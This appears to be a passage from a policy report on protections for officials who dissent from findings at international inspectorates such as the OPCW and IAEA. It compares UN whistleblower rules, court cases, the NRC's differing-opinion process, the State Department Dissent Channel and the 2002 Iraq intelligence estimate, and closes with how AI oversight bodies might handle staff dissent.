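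Their solution is for the authority to investigate sometimes when nobody has complained, and to leave some complaints without action, so that an investigation no longer exposes the witness. The model also implies that a low number of complaints may reflect either good conduct or successful intimidation. If an organisation starts protecting its witnesses, complaints may rise while misconduct falls.

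Reopening findings at random would be a hard way to protect complainants in a small team of specialists. If the OPCW had reopened some of its findings this way, an inspector who doubted the chemistry might have been able to complain anonymously. But by Henderson's account he was the only engineer working on the cylinders at Douma, so his colleagues would have guessed at once who had questioned the findings about the cylinders.

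## What protects an international official who dissents?

If colleagues can guess which inspector complained, that inspector needs protection that doesn't depend on anonymity. In many countries, whistleblower laws let employees sue their employer if they lose their job for reporting wrongdoing. International officials can seldom use these laws, so they have to rely on their organisation's policy against retaliation, the offices that apply it and, in the end, an administrative tribunal.

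Whistleblower policies give some protection to officials who report misconduct, but little to a scientist who merely thinks a finding is wrong. They rarely protect anyone who goes to the press.

### Immunity from national courts

International organisations normally have immunity from national courts, under treaties or agreements with the host country. A Dutch judge ordinarily cannot hear an inspector's employment claim against the OPCW, even though the OPCW is in The Hague. This immunity is meant to stop the host country from controlling the organisation through its courts. If a Dutch court could order the OPCW to reinstate an inspector or hand over a file, other member states would worry about what else it might order.

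Immunity would leave staff with no court if the organisations did not provide one. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that German courts could refuse to hear a claim against the European Space Agency, largely because the workers had another reasonable way to pursue it.

An official usually has to ask the organisation to reconsider, then go to an internal appeals body, before going to a tribunal. Staff of the OPCW, the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) go to the ILO tribunal that ruled on Whelan's punishment. UN Secretariat staff have a Dispute Tribunal and, above it, an Appeals Tribunal. The ILO tribunal has no court above it and can revise its own judgments only on narrow factual grounds. It has done so once in more than 160 applications, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *CSOs Release Statement on Dr Zambon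 Tribunal Result* (2025).

### What the UN Secretariat protects

The UN Secretariat's current policy against retaliation, ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, dates from November 2017. It replaced *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), issued that January, which covered staff, interns and volunteers. The revised text, available in French as *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (2017), added consultants and contractors.

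The policy protects people who cooperate with an authorised audit or investigation, and people who report misconduct. The alleged misconduct must be a breach of the UN's rules by staff, or wrongdoing by anyone that would be "manifestly harmful" to the organisation. The person reporting it must act in good faith and supply evidence for a reasonable belief that it occurred. Reports should go to the Office of Internal Oversight Services, the head of human resources, the head of the department concerned, or a special contact for sexual exploitation and abuse.

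An official who goes to anyone else, such as a journalist, keeps the protection only by meeting three conditions:

- Going outside was necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
- The internal channels were unusable. The official had grounds to fear retaliation from the people who would receive the report, or it was likely that someone would hide or destroy the evidence, or the official had already reported the same information and had gone six months without a written update.
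- The official accepted no payment or other benefit for the disclosure.

If an official qualifies for protection, the administration has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action against the official anyway or did not mean it as punishment. If it cannot, the Ethics Office treats the action as retaliation and recommends a remedy, which can include reinstatement.

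However, the six-month rule depends on whether the organisation replied, not on the quality of the reply. The UN policy did not cover the OPCW, but the Douma dispute shows how the rule would work. Arias answered Whelan's first letter in less than three months, and that brief reply would probably have prevented Whelan from relying on the rule.

### The IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA's *Whistle-blower Policy* (2021) resembles the UN's. Staff must report fraud, corruption and other misconduct, and consultants, interns and outside contractors may also do so, anonymously if they wish. Reports go to the Director of the Office of Internal Oversight Services. The Chief of Ethics reviews complaints of retaliation, and the administration again has the burden of proof. The policy also protects some reports made outside the agency, subject to further conditions.

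Neither text fits an inspector who disagrees with a finding. Suppose an IAEA analyst loses an assignment for arguing that a report on a country's nuclear programme is too mild. The analyst has not accused anyone of theft, harassment or abuse of authority, so the argument was probably not a "protected activity". Under the policy, punishment for anything else does not count as retaliation. The analyst would have to take the matter to the human resources division as a "potential management issue", or allege some other misconduct.

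A chemist who writes that "likely" should read "possible" has no protection, but one who writes that managers suppressed evidence might. This gives dissenters a reason to turn technical disputes into accusations. An accusation will make the managers much angrier and is harder to prove, and if the chemist cannot support it, the protection may not apply.

The Director General also makes the final decision on whether to accept the Chief of Ethics's recommendations. That is awkward when the complaint concerns the Director General, though the official can appeal.

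The protections the OPCW promises its staff are harder to establish. Its confidentiality policy devotes about 15 pages to procedures for breaches. Henderson submitted his file of concerns to the OPCW's internal oversight office in 2019, but it is unclear which rules against retaliation, if any, covered him when he did so. The UN Secretariat's policy does not apply, because the OPCW is independent of the UN.

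### How well the policies work

The most thorough review of these policies is the UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018). The unit, which audits organisations across the UN system, rated 23 policies covering 28 organisations against 22 indicators of good practice. It also surveyed staff and interviewed more than 400 people, including 17 who had reported misconduct and retaliation. The review covered the IAEA, as Third World Network notes, but not the OPCW.

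No policy met the standard in full. In the survey, 45 per cent of respondents said they had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, and fewer than half of those had reported it. The most common reason for not reporting was that they did not trust the organisation to act. Among those who had reported misconduct or helped an audit or investigation, 12.8 per cent said they had suffered retaliation, but only 40 per cent of them reported the retaliation. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, so these figures could be too high.

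Cronin and Afifi also looked at what they call "respectful dissent", which means expressing an opinion that is unpopular or conflicts with the organisation's position. Because such dissent involves no misconduct, they concluded that "very little can be done to effectively protect staff" who suffer for it. Nearly a quarter of the personnel cases they studied were of this kind or began that way. All of these staff members had suffered severe retaliation. Most of the cases involved disclosures to governments or the press, and half ended in resignation and litigation.

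These findings are alarming, but they come from a handful of cases. If the cases are those of the 17 people interviewed, a quarter is about four. The cases also came to the Unit's attention because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often dissent leads to punishment. But they suggest that the Douma dispute followed a pattern seen in other cases. Cronin and Afifi urged the heads of organisations to create forums for dissent, though they did not include this among their 11 numbered recommendations.

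Few complaints of retaliation succeed, and this has changed little since the review. The United Nations' *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) allows a rough comparison, although it mainly covers the Secretariat.

| | 18 UN organisations, 2012–2016 | UN Ethics Office, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 278 filed | 223 preliminary reviews completed |
| Credible at first review | 62 (22%) | 39 (17%) |
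| Retaliation established | 20 (7%) | 14 (6%) |

A low success rate could mean that most complaints are weak or that the offices are too strict. Cronin and Afifi found one reason to suspect strictness. The ILO tribunal had ruled for the complainant in 66 per cent of retaliation-related cases, all from organisations with no independent way to appeal when an ethics office rejected a complaint. People with weak cases probably give up before they reach a tribunal, so the error rate inside the organisations must be lower than that. Even so, a second review seems to matter. In 2025 the chair of the UN's Ethics Panel reviewed ten decisions by other ethics offices and reversed four, compared with three of 30 in the previous four years.

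Some organisations have rewritten their rules since 2018. When the review was done, the IAEA was one of two organisations that did not send retaliation complaints to an ethics office, but under its 2021 policy it does. WHO's *Preventing and Addressing Retaliation* (2023) replaced a 2015 policy. The UN Ethics Office now reports directly to the General Assembly, which makes it more independent of the Secretary-General. It received 284 enquiries about retaliation in 2025, up from 128 in 2021. The rise could reflect more retaliation or more trust in the office.

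### Francesco Zambon and the WHO

In May 2020 the WHO published a report on Italy's response to COVID-19 and withdrew it within a day. Its lead author, Francesco Zambon, said that a WHO Assistant Director-General had pressed him to write that Italy had updated its pandemic plan in 2016. Zambon refused, maintaining that the plan had not changed since 2006. According to Transparency International's *UN agencies are failing whistleblowers*, he raised the matter internally first and later went public. He said he was then demoted and isolated.

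His complaint fits a misconduct policy much better than Whelan's or Henderson's because he alleged that a superior had asked him to falsify a date. An internal WHO appeals board found that he was most likely entitled to whistleblower protection. The WHO did not accept this finding, and in February 2025 the ILO tribunal dismissed his claim of retaliation. It awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs only because the WHO should have publicly distanced itself from allegedly defamatory statements that the Assistant Director-General had made about him.

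The best available account of the tribunal's reasoning comes from the Whistleblowing International Network and its allies, who had filed a brief criticising the WHO's framework. They report that the tribunal refused Zambon protection partly because he had a "personal interest" in his report, and that it considered an alleged threat of dismissal irrelevant because the threat came before publication.

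If that summary is accurate, the first point is bad for scientific dissenters. The person best placed to notice that someone has distorted a report is often its author, and authors nearly always have a personal interest in their work. Whelan had drafted the text he was defending, and Henderson had written the study he wanted the OPCW to consider. The reasoning on threats is also hard to defend as a matter of policy, because someone who wants to suppress a report will make the threat before it appears.

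The groups complained that the tribunal had not properly explained its judgment. The WHO disagreed, telling Brussels Signal that the judgment set out in detail why Zambon had received damages (*WHO withdrew critical Covid report at request of China and Italian government*, 2025).

### Ernest Hunt and the UN pension fund

Ernest Hunt was a senior investment officer at the UN's staff pension fund. In July 2019 he and six colleagues complained to the Office of Internal Oversight Services about the fund's head of investments and another manager. Hunt objected to a planned infrastructure investment. He thought that inexperienced staff were vetting it and that the head of investments was pushing it through despite a conflict of interest. That December he discussed the investment with a financial journalist and gave her an internal memo containing his objections.

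The UN dismissed Hunt in 2023 for his disclosures, for harassing a junior colleague, and for running a tourist railway without permission. Hunt argued that he was already a recognised whistleblower. He said the Ethics Office had accepted that his original complaint was protected and had found a credible case of retaliation.

In June 2025 the United Nations Appeals Tribunal rejected Hunt's appeal in *Ernest Edward Hunt v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025). It held that protection covers a particular report, not the whistleblower's later actions. Hunt's contact with the press therefore had to meet the conditions for protection separately, and it did not. He had not shown that it was necessary to prevent substantive damage to the UN's operations, or that he had reason to fear retaliation from the offices meant to receive his report. He had also waited less than five months instead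 of the required six.

The case is an imperfect test of how the UN treats press disclosures, because the lower court thought Hunt's conduct left no alternative to dismissal, especially given the UN's zero-tolerance policy on harassment. But it shows how strictly the judges read the conditions. They also held that the findings against him would stand even if he was right about mismanagement at the fund.

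The Appeals Tribunal was more forgiving towards the administration. The lower court had ordered the Secretary-General to produce oversight documents that Hunt wanted, and the Secretary-General had refused. The Tribunal found the refusal "troubling" and warned that future defiance could have consequences, but imposed none.

### Two broader standards

The European Court of Human Rights gives more weight to the public's interest in the information. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. The practices the documents described were legal. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, and in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) the European court ruled by 12 votes to 5 that this violated his freedom of expression.

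The court applied six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008): whether the person had other channels, the public interest in the information, whether it was authentic, how much harm the disclosure did, whether the person acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was. In *Halet* it confirmed that the public interest can extend beyond illegal or reprehensible conduct. It can include information about a matter of public debate that helps people decide whether something harmful is going on, although such information carries less weight than proof of a crime.

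Scientific dissent fits this third category quite well. An inspector could argue that the public needed to know toxicologists doubted the chlorine explanation, without having to prove that anyone had suppressed their opinion for bad reasons.

The Tshwane Principles (2013), which civil society groups and academic centres drafted after consulting more than 500 experts, deal with national security secrets. They would protect public servants who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including corruption, human rights violations and dangers to public health, even if the information is classified. Officials should normally try internal channels or an independent oversight body first, but they may go public if that body fails to investigate effectively. For disclosures that do not qualify, the Principles recommend a defence in court where the public interest in the information outweighs the interest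 in secrecy.

| | UN Secretariat policy | *Halet v. Luxembourg* | Tshwane Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the disclosure | Misconduct or wrongdoing | Illegal or reprehensible conduct, or a matter of public debate | Listed kinds of wrongdoing, with a wider public-interest defence |
| Effect of an inadequate internal response | A written update within six months rules out one ground for going outside | Can justify going outside | Can justify going public |
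| Harm from the information | No separate test | The court weighs it against the public interest | The person must reasonably believe the benefit is greater, and disclose no more than necessary |
| Legal force | Binds the UN Secretariat | Guides courts in the 46 states of the Council of Europe | None |

Neither of the broader standards binds the OPCW or the IAEA, because the European Convention on Human Rights applies to states and the Principles are recommendations to states. An administrative tribunal could draw on them, but an official deciding whether to speak to a journalist could not count on it to do so.

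### Dangerous material and other people's secrets

Halet's documents could embarrass companies and their accountants, but an inspector's files might help someone make a weapon or find a witness, and a tribunal that later ruled against the leaker could not make them secret again. The leaker may also misjudge the danger, because an engineer sees only part of a case under the need-to-know rule and might release a photograph without realising that it shows where a witness lives.

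Protecting such disclosures could also leave an inspectorate with less evidence. Carnegie and Carson's findings on the IAEA suggest that a government is likely to share less if it knows that any official with a grievance can pass its material to a newspaper without losing their job.

But a total ban on going public leaves officials with only internal channels, which usually end with the head of the organisation, who may have approved the disputed finding. Managers have more reason to answer a complaint properly if a bad answer would free the official to go public. A total ban also punishes leaking a redacted memo as severely as leaking a full set of site plans, so leakers have no incentive to be careful and may hand over whatever is most persuasive.

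The case for secrecy also depends on whose information it is. The OPCW may release a state's classified information if that state agrees, but in a chemical weapons investigation that state may be the suspect. If the OPCW always deferred to the owner, a government could block the disclosure of evidence against itself. A state's ownership of information is therefore a weaker reason for secrecy than the danger of releasing it, although ownership still matters when a state has supplied intelligence voluntarily and could stop doing so.

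The case for protecting an official who discloses a disagreement depends largely on whether the official can describe it without revealing anything dangerous. Whelan's main complaint about the toxicologists meets this condition, because he could have told a journalist about their doubts without naming them or releasing any photographs. The details were Highly Protected, but knowing that there was a disagreement would hardly help anyone build a weapon. Protecting such a disclosure seems justified if the official has first made an honest attempt to use the internal channels.

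Henderson's USB drive would fail this test because it held more secret material than a reader needed to understand the dispute. In some disagreements, even a careful official would fail. If IAEA experts disagree about whether a warhead design would work, they can hardly explain why without describing the design. They need to take that argument to someone with the clearance to hear it and enough independence to act on it, rather than to the press.

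## Which internal channels for expert disagreement have worked?

Staff at the US State Department, the US intelligence agencies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, have long had formal ways to argue that a secret or sensitive judgement is wrong. These procedures deal with disagreements over judgement, so an engineer or diplomat can use them without accusing anyone of misconduct.

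Dissenters who use these channels rarely seem to change the decision. The channels have been most useful where managers had to answer in writing and the argument stayed on file for others to check. The NRC has the strongest rules on both, and it is also the closest match to an international inspectorate because it is a technical regulator that holds security-sensitive material.

### How the NRC handles a differing view

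The NRC has separate procedures for objecting to drafts and to finished decisions. The non-concurrence process covers drafts and is open to staff whose job is to review and comment on the document, according to *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015). They can decline to approve the draft and explain why, and the official who signs it has to address the objection. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), even if the same objection has already failed as a non-concurrence.

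The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the steps for a DPO:

1. The employee describes the agency's position, the differing view, and what could happen if the agency does not change its mind. The employee can also suggest people for the review panel.
2. A programme manager has 10 business days to screen the filing, and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
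3. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the issue and reports within 75 business days. One member should come from the employee's list. The chair normally comes from another office and can never be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss.
4. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within 30 business days and sends the employee the reasons.
5. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, or in some cases to the commissioners. Their decision is final.

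The NRC aimed to finish a case within 135 business days and any appeal within another 77. It shortened these goals in 2026.

Some of the rules would have helped at the OPCW. Before the review starts, the panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it, so both sides know what they are arguing about. The panel is supposed to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives, whereas the OPCW's inquiry report mentioned that both Douma inspectors had returned at a lower grade. Employees can also prepare a DPO during working hours. Henderson got into trouble over his study of the cylinders partly because of a dispute about whether he had permission to do it.

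Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can include classified details in a differing professional opinion (DPO) as long as the document is properly marked and kept in the right storage system. While the case is open, only people with a need to know receive the file. Afterwards the NRC keeps it for 30 years and lists the case on an internal website so other staff can learn how it ended. The employee can ask the NRC to publish the file, and managers decide which parts to release. The public version can omit the employee's name.

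The weak point is the fourth step. The panel is fairly independent, but its report is only advice, and the manager who receives it normally runs the office whose work is in dispute. That manager can therefore overrule three outside experts to defend a subordinate's decision. But the employee gets a copy of the report, which makes overruling the panel more awkward, and an appeal goes to someone more senior.

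The NRC does not accept anonymous DPOs, but an employee who is worried about reprisals can ask a manager to file one on their behalf. In a small team, colleagues may still guess who raised the concern. The NRC forbids reprisals, though the ban is poor evidence that they are rare. In 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisal and "chilling effect" among its own staff and took it into account when it revised the rules, which suggests managers thought the problem was real.

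### The earthquake dispute at Diablo Canyon

For about five years, Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported a previously unknown fault just offshore. Peck came to believe that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He argued that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that the safety equipment would survive such shaking.

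NRC managers replied that the owner had already studied a powerful earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, and that the newly calculated shaking was within what the plant could withstand. Peck thought this was the wrong comparison because the Hosgri study had used more lenient assumptions than the licence required for its main earthquake standard. The two sides disagreed mainly about which engineering test applied, rather than about geology.

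Peck filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a DPO in July 2013. The panel did not support him, and the head of the NRC's reactor office rejected the DPO in May 2014. While Peck's appeal was pending that August, the Associated Press obtained the DPO and reported that a federal expert wanted the plant closed. In September the Executive Director for Operations rejected the appeal, and the NRC published the case file.

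Peck lost at every stage, and the final decision came about 14 months after he filed his DPO. But the public could then read his argument alongside the panel's report and the managers' reasons. Readers of Henderson's leaked study couldn't make that comparison, because the OPCW never published the reports of the three experts who disagreed with him. For a few weeks the public had only Peck's side, so the NRC could have avoided some of the alarm by finishing sooner.

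*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes another case that shows why speed matters. One of two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator out of action. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the NRC agreed, and at least one staff member filed a DPO in protest. If the NRC took the full 135 business days to decide such a case, its answer would arrive about four months after the 62 days were over.

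### Faster deadlines in 2026

The NRC has now cut its deadlines. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the agency to ensure that differing opinions affect its schedule only in proportion to their importance for safety, and a 2025 executive order required broader reforms. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also argued that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources".

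Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes new rules under which the NRC aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, down from a historical 59, and a differing professional opinion (DPO) in 11 to 21 business days, down from 135. Staff score each objection for its importance to safety and check whether the agency has dealt with it before. Reviewers work on the case full-time instead of fitting it around their normal jobs.

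The last change could save a lot of time without weakening the review, because a panel member who gives a case one day a week does only 15 days' work in 75 business days. But the NRC tried the new process on only two cases before launch, both non-concurrences. They took an average of 7.5 business days, which is encouraging for disputes over drafts but does not show that a panel can properly review a dispute like Peck's in a month.

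A low score does little harm when an objection only repeats an old one. But people who dissent about safety often think the agency has underestimated a danger, so a low score may be based on the estimate they dispute. The new system will be fairer if they can challenge the score.

The reform's supporters have a point about delay, since 59 business days is nearly three months. There is less evidence that staff use the procedures to obstruct the agency's work. Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, told Nuclear News that they are used about 10 times a year or fewer, while the NRC makes thousands of decisions. A DPO also concerns a position the agency has already adopted, so filing one need not delay anything. Neither King nor the 2023 directive gives a figure for how often a differing view changes the result.

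### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The Dissent Channel lets American diplomats tell the Secretary of State that a policy is wrong. Many accounts trace it to the Vietnam War, but Langbart (2017), in *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State*, stresses that it grew directly out of a 1970 management reform. The war and the reform were connected. That year, more than 50 officers signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. When it leaked, President Nixon demanded that the department fire them, but it did not.

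The State Department recognised a right to dissent in February 1971. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the department issued its first detailed instructions that November, telling staff to keep dissent in-house but not requiring anyone to act on it. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected. In December, according to Langbart, Secretary of State William Rogers made the Policy and Coordination Staff responsible for dissent messages. The department explained how it would handle them in April 1972. The Policy Planning Staff, which succeeded the Policy and Coordination Staff, still runs the channel.

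The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) describes the rules in force that year. A dissent message did not need a supervisor's approval, and an ambassador had to transmit it even if he or she disagreed. Copies went to the Secretary and a few other senior officials. The Policy Planning Staff had to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The Open Forum's chair checked each reply. Managers could not hold a dissent against its author in a performance review, and anyone who retaliated or revealed an author's name faced discipline.

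There was no independent panel and no appeal. The Policy Planning Staff works for the Secretary, so dissenters get their reply from the office of the person whose policy they dispute. This arrangement is easier to defend for foreign policy than for a laboratory result, because elected governments are entitled to choose a policy that their diplomats dislike.

Few people use the US State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) put the Foreign Service and Civil Service at about 25,000 people, so there was roughly one message a year for every 2,800 of them. The department also had about 50,000 locally employed staff, but only US citizens may use the channel.

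The number has fallen very low at times. During the Reagan administration, the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reported that many officers openly said they were afraid to use the channel, and that only five had used it in the previous year. The department's Director General suggested the decline might be a sign of success. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) gives a low of two messages in 2000. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) cited another year with only a handful as evidence that people were reluctant to speak up. The totals alone do not show which explanation is right.

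The most famous dissenter, Archer Blood, did suffer for it. In April 1971, staff at the US consulate in Dhaka protested against American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh, and Blood, the consul general, added a note supporting them. He did not know that the White House was secretly using Pakistan as a go-between with China. According to the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, the State Department recalled him and his career never recovered. Only two months before the protest, the department had told officers that they could dissent without fear of penalty, so his case must have discouraged others for years.

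### Do dissent messages have any effect?

The Congressional Research Service concluded that the messages "may rarely impact foreign policy". It found one likely exception, a 1992 message on Bosnia that some credit with helping to bring about the Dayton peace agreement three years later. Berndt and Holzer are more positive, saying that messages have led to policy reviews, changed timetables and brought other people into the discussion. The recent examples are classified, and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so she was well placed to know its effects but also had reason to defend it.

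Both assessments may be right, because they draw on different messages. The Congressional Research Service could examine only those that had become public. Diplomats have more reason to leak a message that failed than one that persuaded the Secretary to adjust a timetable, so the public record probably makes the channel look less effective than it is. Even so, there is little evidence that the channel often reverses a major policy.

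Two leaked messages show the limits of internal channels. In 2016, a group of 51 diplomats urged the Obama administration to use military force against Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, but the administration did not change course. In January 2017, nearly 1,000 people reportedly signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House responded that officials who disagreed should quit, according to a New York Times headline cited in *Stifling Dissent* (2020). The message was addressed to the Secretary of State, who could not have lifted the ban alone because it was the president's order.

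The number of signatures also made secrecy hard. If each person who sees a message had a 1% chance of leaking it, a message with one author would leak 1% of the time, one with 51 signatures about 40% of the time, and one with 1,000 almost always. Collecting signatures shows how widely staff share a view, but it turns a confidential argument into a petition. The NRC's procedure puts less pressure on dissenters to recruit colleagues, because a panel can test a dissent from a single person.

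Berndt and Holzer think leaks undermine the channel by turning it into a political weapon. Henry Kissinger believed in 1971 that the Dhaka staff had written their protest to be leaked. But the letter about Cambodia leaked before the channel existed, so abolishing the channel would hardly keep dissent private. The public has also learned important information from some leaks. Twenty-three officials at the US embassy in Kabul warned in July 2021 that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged the department to speed up evacuations. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, and the press learned of the warning within days.

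A House committee then demanded the Kabul message. The department resisted for well over a year before letting members read it with the names removed. The department feared that diplomats would stop writing candidly if politicians could read their dissents, a concern that the Congressional Research Service had raised in 2017. Removing the names seems a reasonable compromise, at least when there are too many possible authors for readers to guess who wrote the message.

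Outsiders also find it hard to check whether the department keeps its promise to reply. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, staff sent a dissent calling on the department to denounce it. That November, the National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021) noted that a freedom of information request had not revealed whether the department replied.

The channel still exists. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter of its staff manual updated in April, says employees may use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". Another part of the manual, dated January 2026, exempts dissent messages from the department's review of what staff say about its work.

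Diplomats may not believe these assurances. In the American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some said that reports from the field had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The union surveyed 6,400 members and received 1,061 responses, which it warns in its press release may not represent the whole service. Unhappy members were probably more likely to respond. But any diplomats who are afraid to put bad news in an ordinary report, even if they are a minority, are unlikely to send a formal dissent to the Secretary.

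### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

American intelligence agencies can record their disagreements in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the agencies that work on a subject. Their analysts review the draft together, and the heads of the agencies approve the final text. An agency that rejects a judgement can add its own view under its own name. Individual analysts do not have this right and must first persuade their agency.

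In September 2002 senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before they voted on whether to authorise a war. Intelligence agencies produced a classified document of more than 90 pages in about three weeks. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

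The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was probably making a limited effort to get them, but it did not see "a compelling case" that he had a full programme. It thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. Air Force intelligence dissented about Iraq's small drones.

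On 4 October the CIA released a much shorter public paper. Readers of the two versions got quite different impressions.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding it; INR found the evidence inadequate | INR's dissent left out | Iraq had not restarted the programme it ended in 1991 |
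| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges; INR and the Energy Department disagreed | "Some" specialists disagreed, with no agencies named | The tubes were for rockets |
| Small drones | Most agencies thought they were probably for biological weapons; the Air Force thought they were mainly for reconnaissance | Air Force's dissent left out | No evidence that they were for biological weapons |
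| Chemical and biological weapons | All the agencies believed Iraq had them | Same judgement | No stockpiles |

The dissenters were right, or closer to the truth, on the first three subjects. On the fourth, the stockpiles, nobody dissented from a judgment that was wrong. Recording disagreement cannot help when all the experts share the same mistaken assumption. Readers who trusted INR because of its record on the tubes would still have believed that the stockpiles existed.

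The public paper reduced the procedure's usefulness most. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had misrepresented their judgements to the public by dropping the qualifications. If the paper had named the Energy Department, readers would have known that the doubts about the centrifuge theory came from the centrifuge experts, and this disclosure seems unlikely to have helped Iraq.

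Members of Congress could read the classified version, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had gone beyond the five-page summary. INR's view of the nuclear programme was near the front, but its comment on African uranium was in an annex. White House officials said in July 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole document. Bush had told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and the White House later admitted that the sentence should not have been in his speech.

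INR had more success with its own boss, Secretary of State Colin Powell. When he was preparing to address the UN Security Council in February 2003, INR reviewed the draft and marked 38 claims as weak or unsupported. The Senate committee found that 28 of them were removed or changed in later versions. Powell kept the claim about the tubes, though he told the Council that experts disagreed. INR's objections had more effect this time because they reached Powell directly, concerned particular sentences, and arrived while he could still change the speech.

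### Which features made a difference?

| | NRC's Differing Professional Opinions | Dissent Channel | Intelligence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dissent | Employees and contractors | US citizen employees | Agencies |
| Who examines the dissent | A panel, mostly from outside the dissenter's chain of command | The Policy Planning Staff | The other agencies, while drafting |
| Who decides | Head of the office concerned, then a more senior official on appeal | Secretary of State, if the policy is the department's own | Each agency decides whether to dissent |
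| Written reply | Yes, with reasons | Yes | No separate reply |
| Who can read the dissent | Staff with a need to know, and the public if managers agree | A few senior officials | Everyone cleared to read the estimate |

A permanent record was valuable in all three cases, though mostly to people who came later. Investigators could establish in 2004 that INR had doubted the uranium reports in 2002, because the estimate included its dissent. An organisation that keeps such records can also learn which of its experts tend to be right when they disagree with their colleagues, but only if it reviews the records in time to inform later decisions.

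Placing the dissent next to the decision helps more, because a busy reader doesn't have to look for the objection in an annex. The NRC requires staff to attach the DPO file when a disputed document goes to the commissioners. Similarly, in ordinary disagreements between State Department offices, the official who makes the final decision must receive the dissenting office's memorandum along with the proposal.

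A reviewer outside the chain of command matters most for technical disputes, where an expert with no stake in the outcome can check a calculation. Only the NRC routinely provides one. Henderson asked the OPCW for something very similar when he proposed a meeting with the three outside engineers. They might well have told him that his minimum drop height of 500 metres was unjustified, years before the OPCW said so publicly.

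A written reply shows dissenters whether the manager understood their objection, even if they lose. But its usefulness depends on the rules about what it must contain. The NRC requires enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning, while Arias could answer Whelan's detailed letter by saying that he had confidence in the report.

Dissent also has to reach someone who can act on it in time. Peck's appeal took more than a year to reach an official with the authority to act. The diplomats who opposed the travel ban wrote quickly, but to a department that had not issued it. For an inspectorate, the best time to raise dissent is usually before publication, when changing "likely" to "possible" takes a short discussion rather than a public retraction.

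## How could an AI oversight body let its staff dissent without exposing secrets?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its procedures over decades of arguments about reactors. AI oversight bodies, the public or international institutions that evaluate AI systems or check compliance with AI rules, are only a few years old. As of late 2026, none can send inspectors into a country under a treaty, as the OPCW and the IAEA can. But they already hold dangerous secrets, and their experts will sometimes disagree about what the evidence means.

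### How existing AI bodies handle disagreement

Two of the best-known national bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both test AI models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation, and publish some of what they learn. For example, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws lessons from a contest in which people attacked AI agents. It is unclear whether either institute has a formal way to record that an evaluator disputes a finding.

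General employment law protects some staff who dissent. Since 2012, US law has protected federal employees who disclose censorship of research if, for example, they reasonably believe it creates a substantial danger to public health or safety. This could help an evaluator whose manager suppressed a result, but probably not one who only lost an argument about it.

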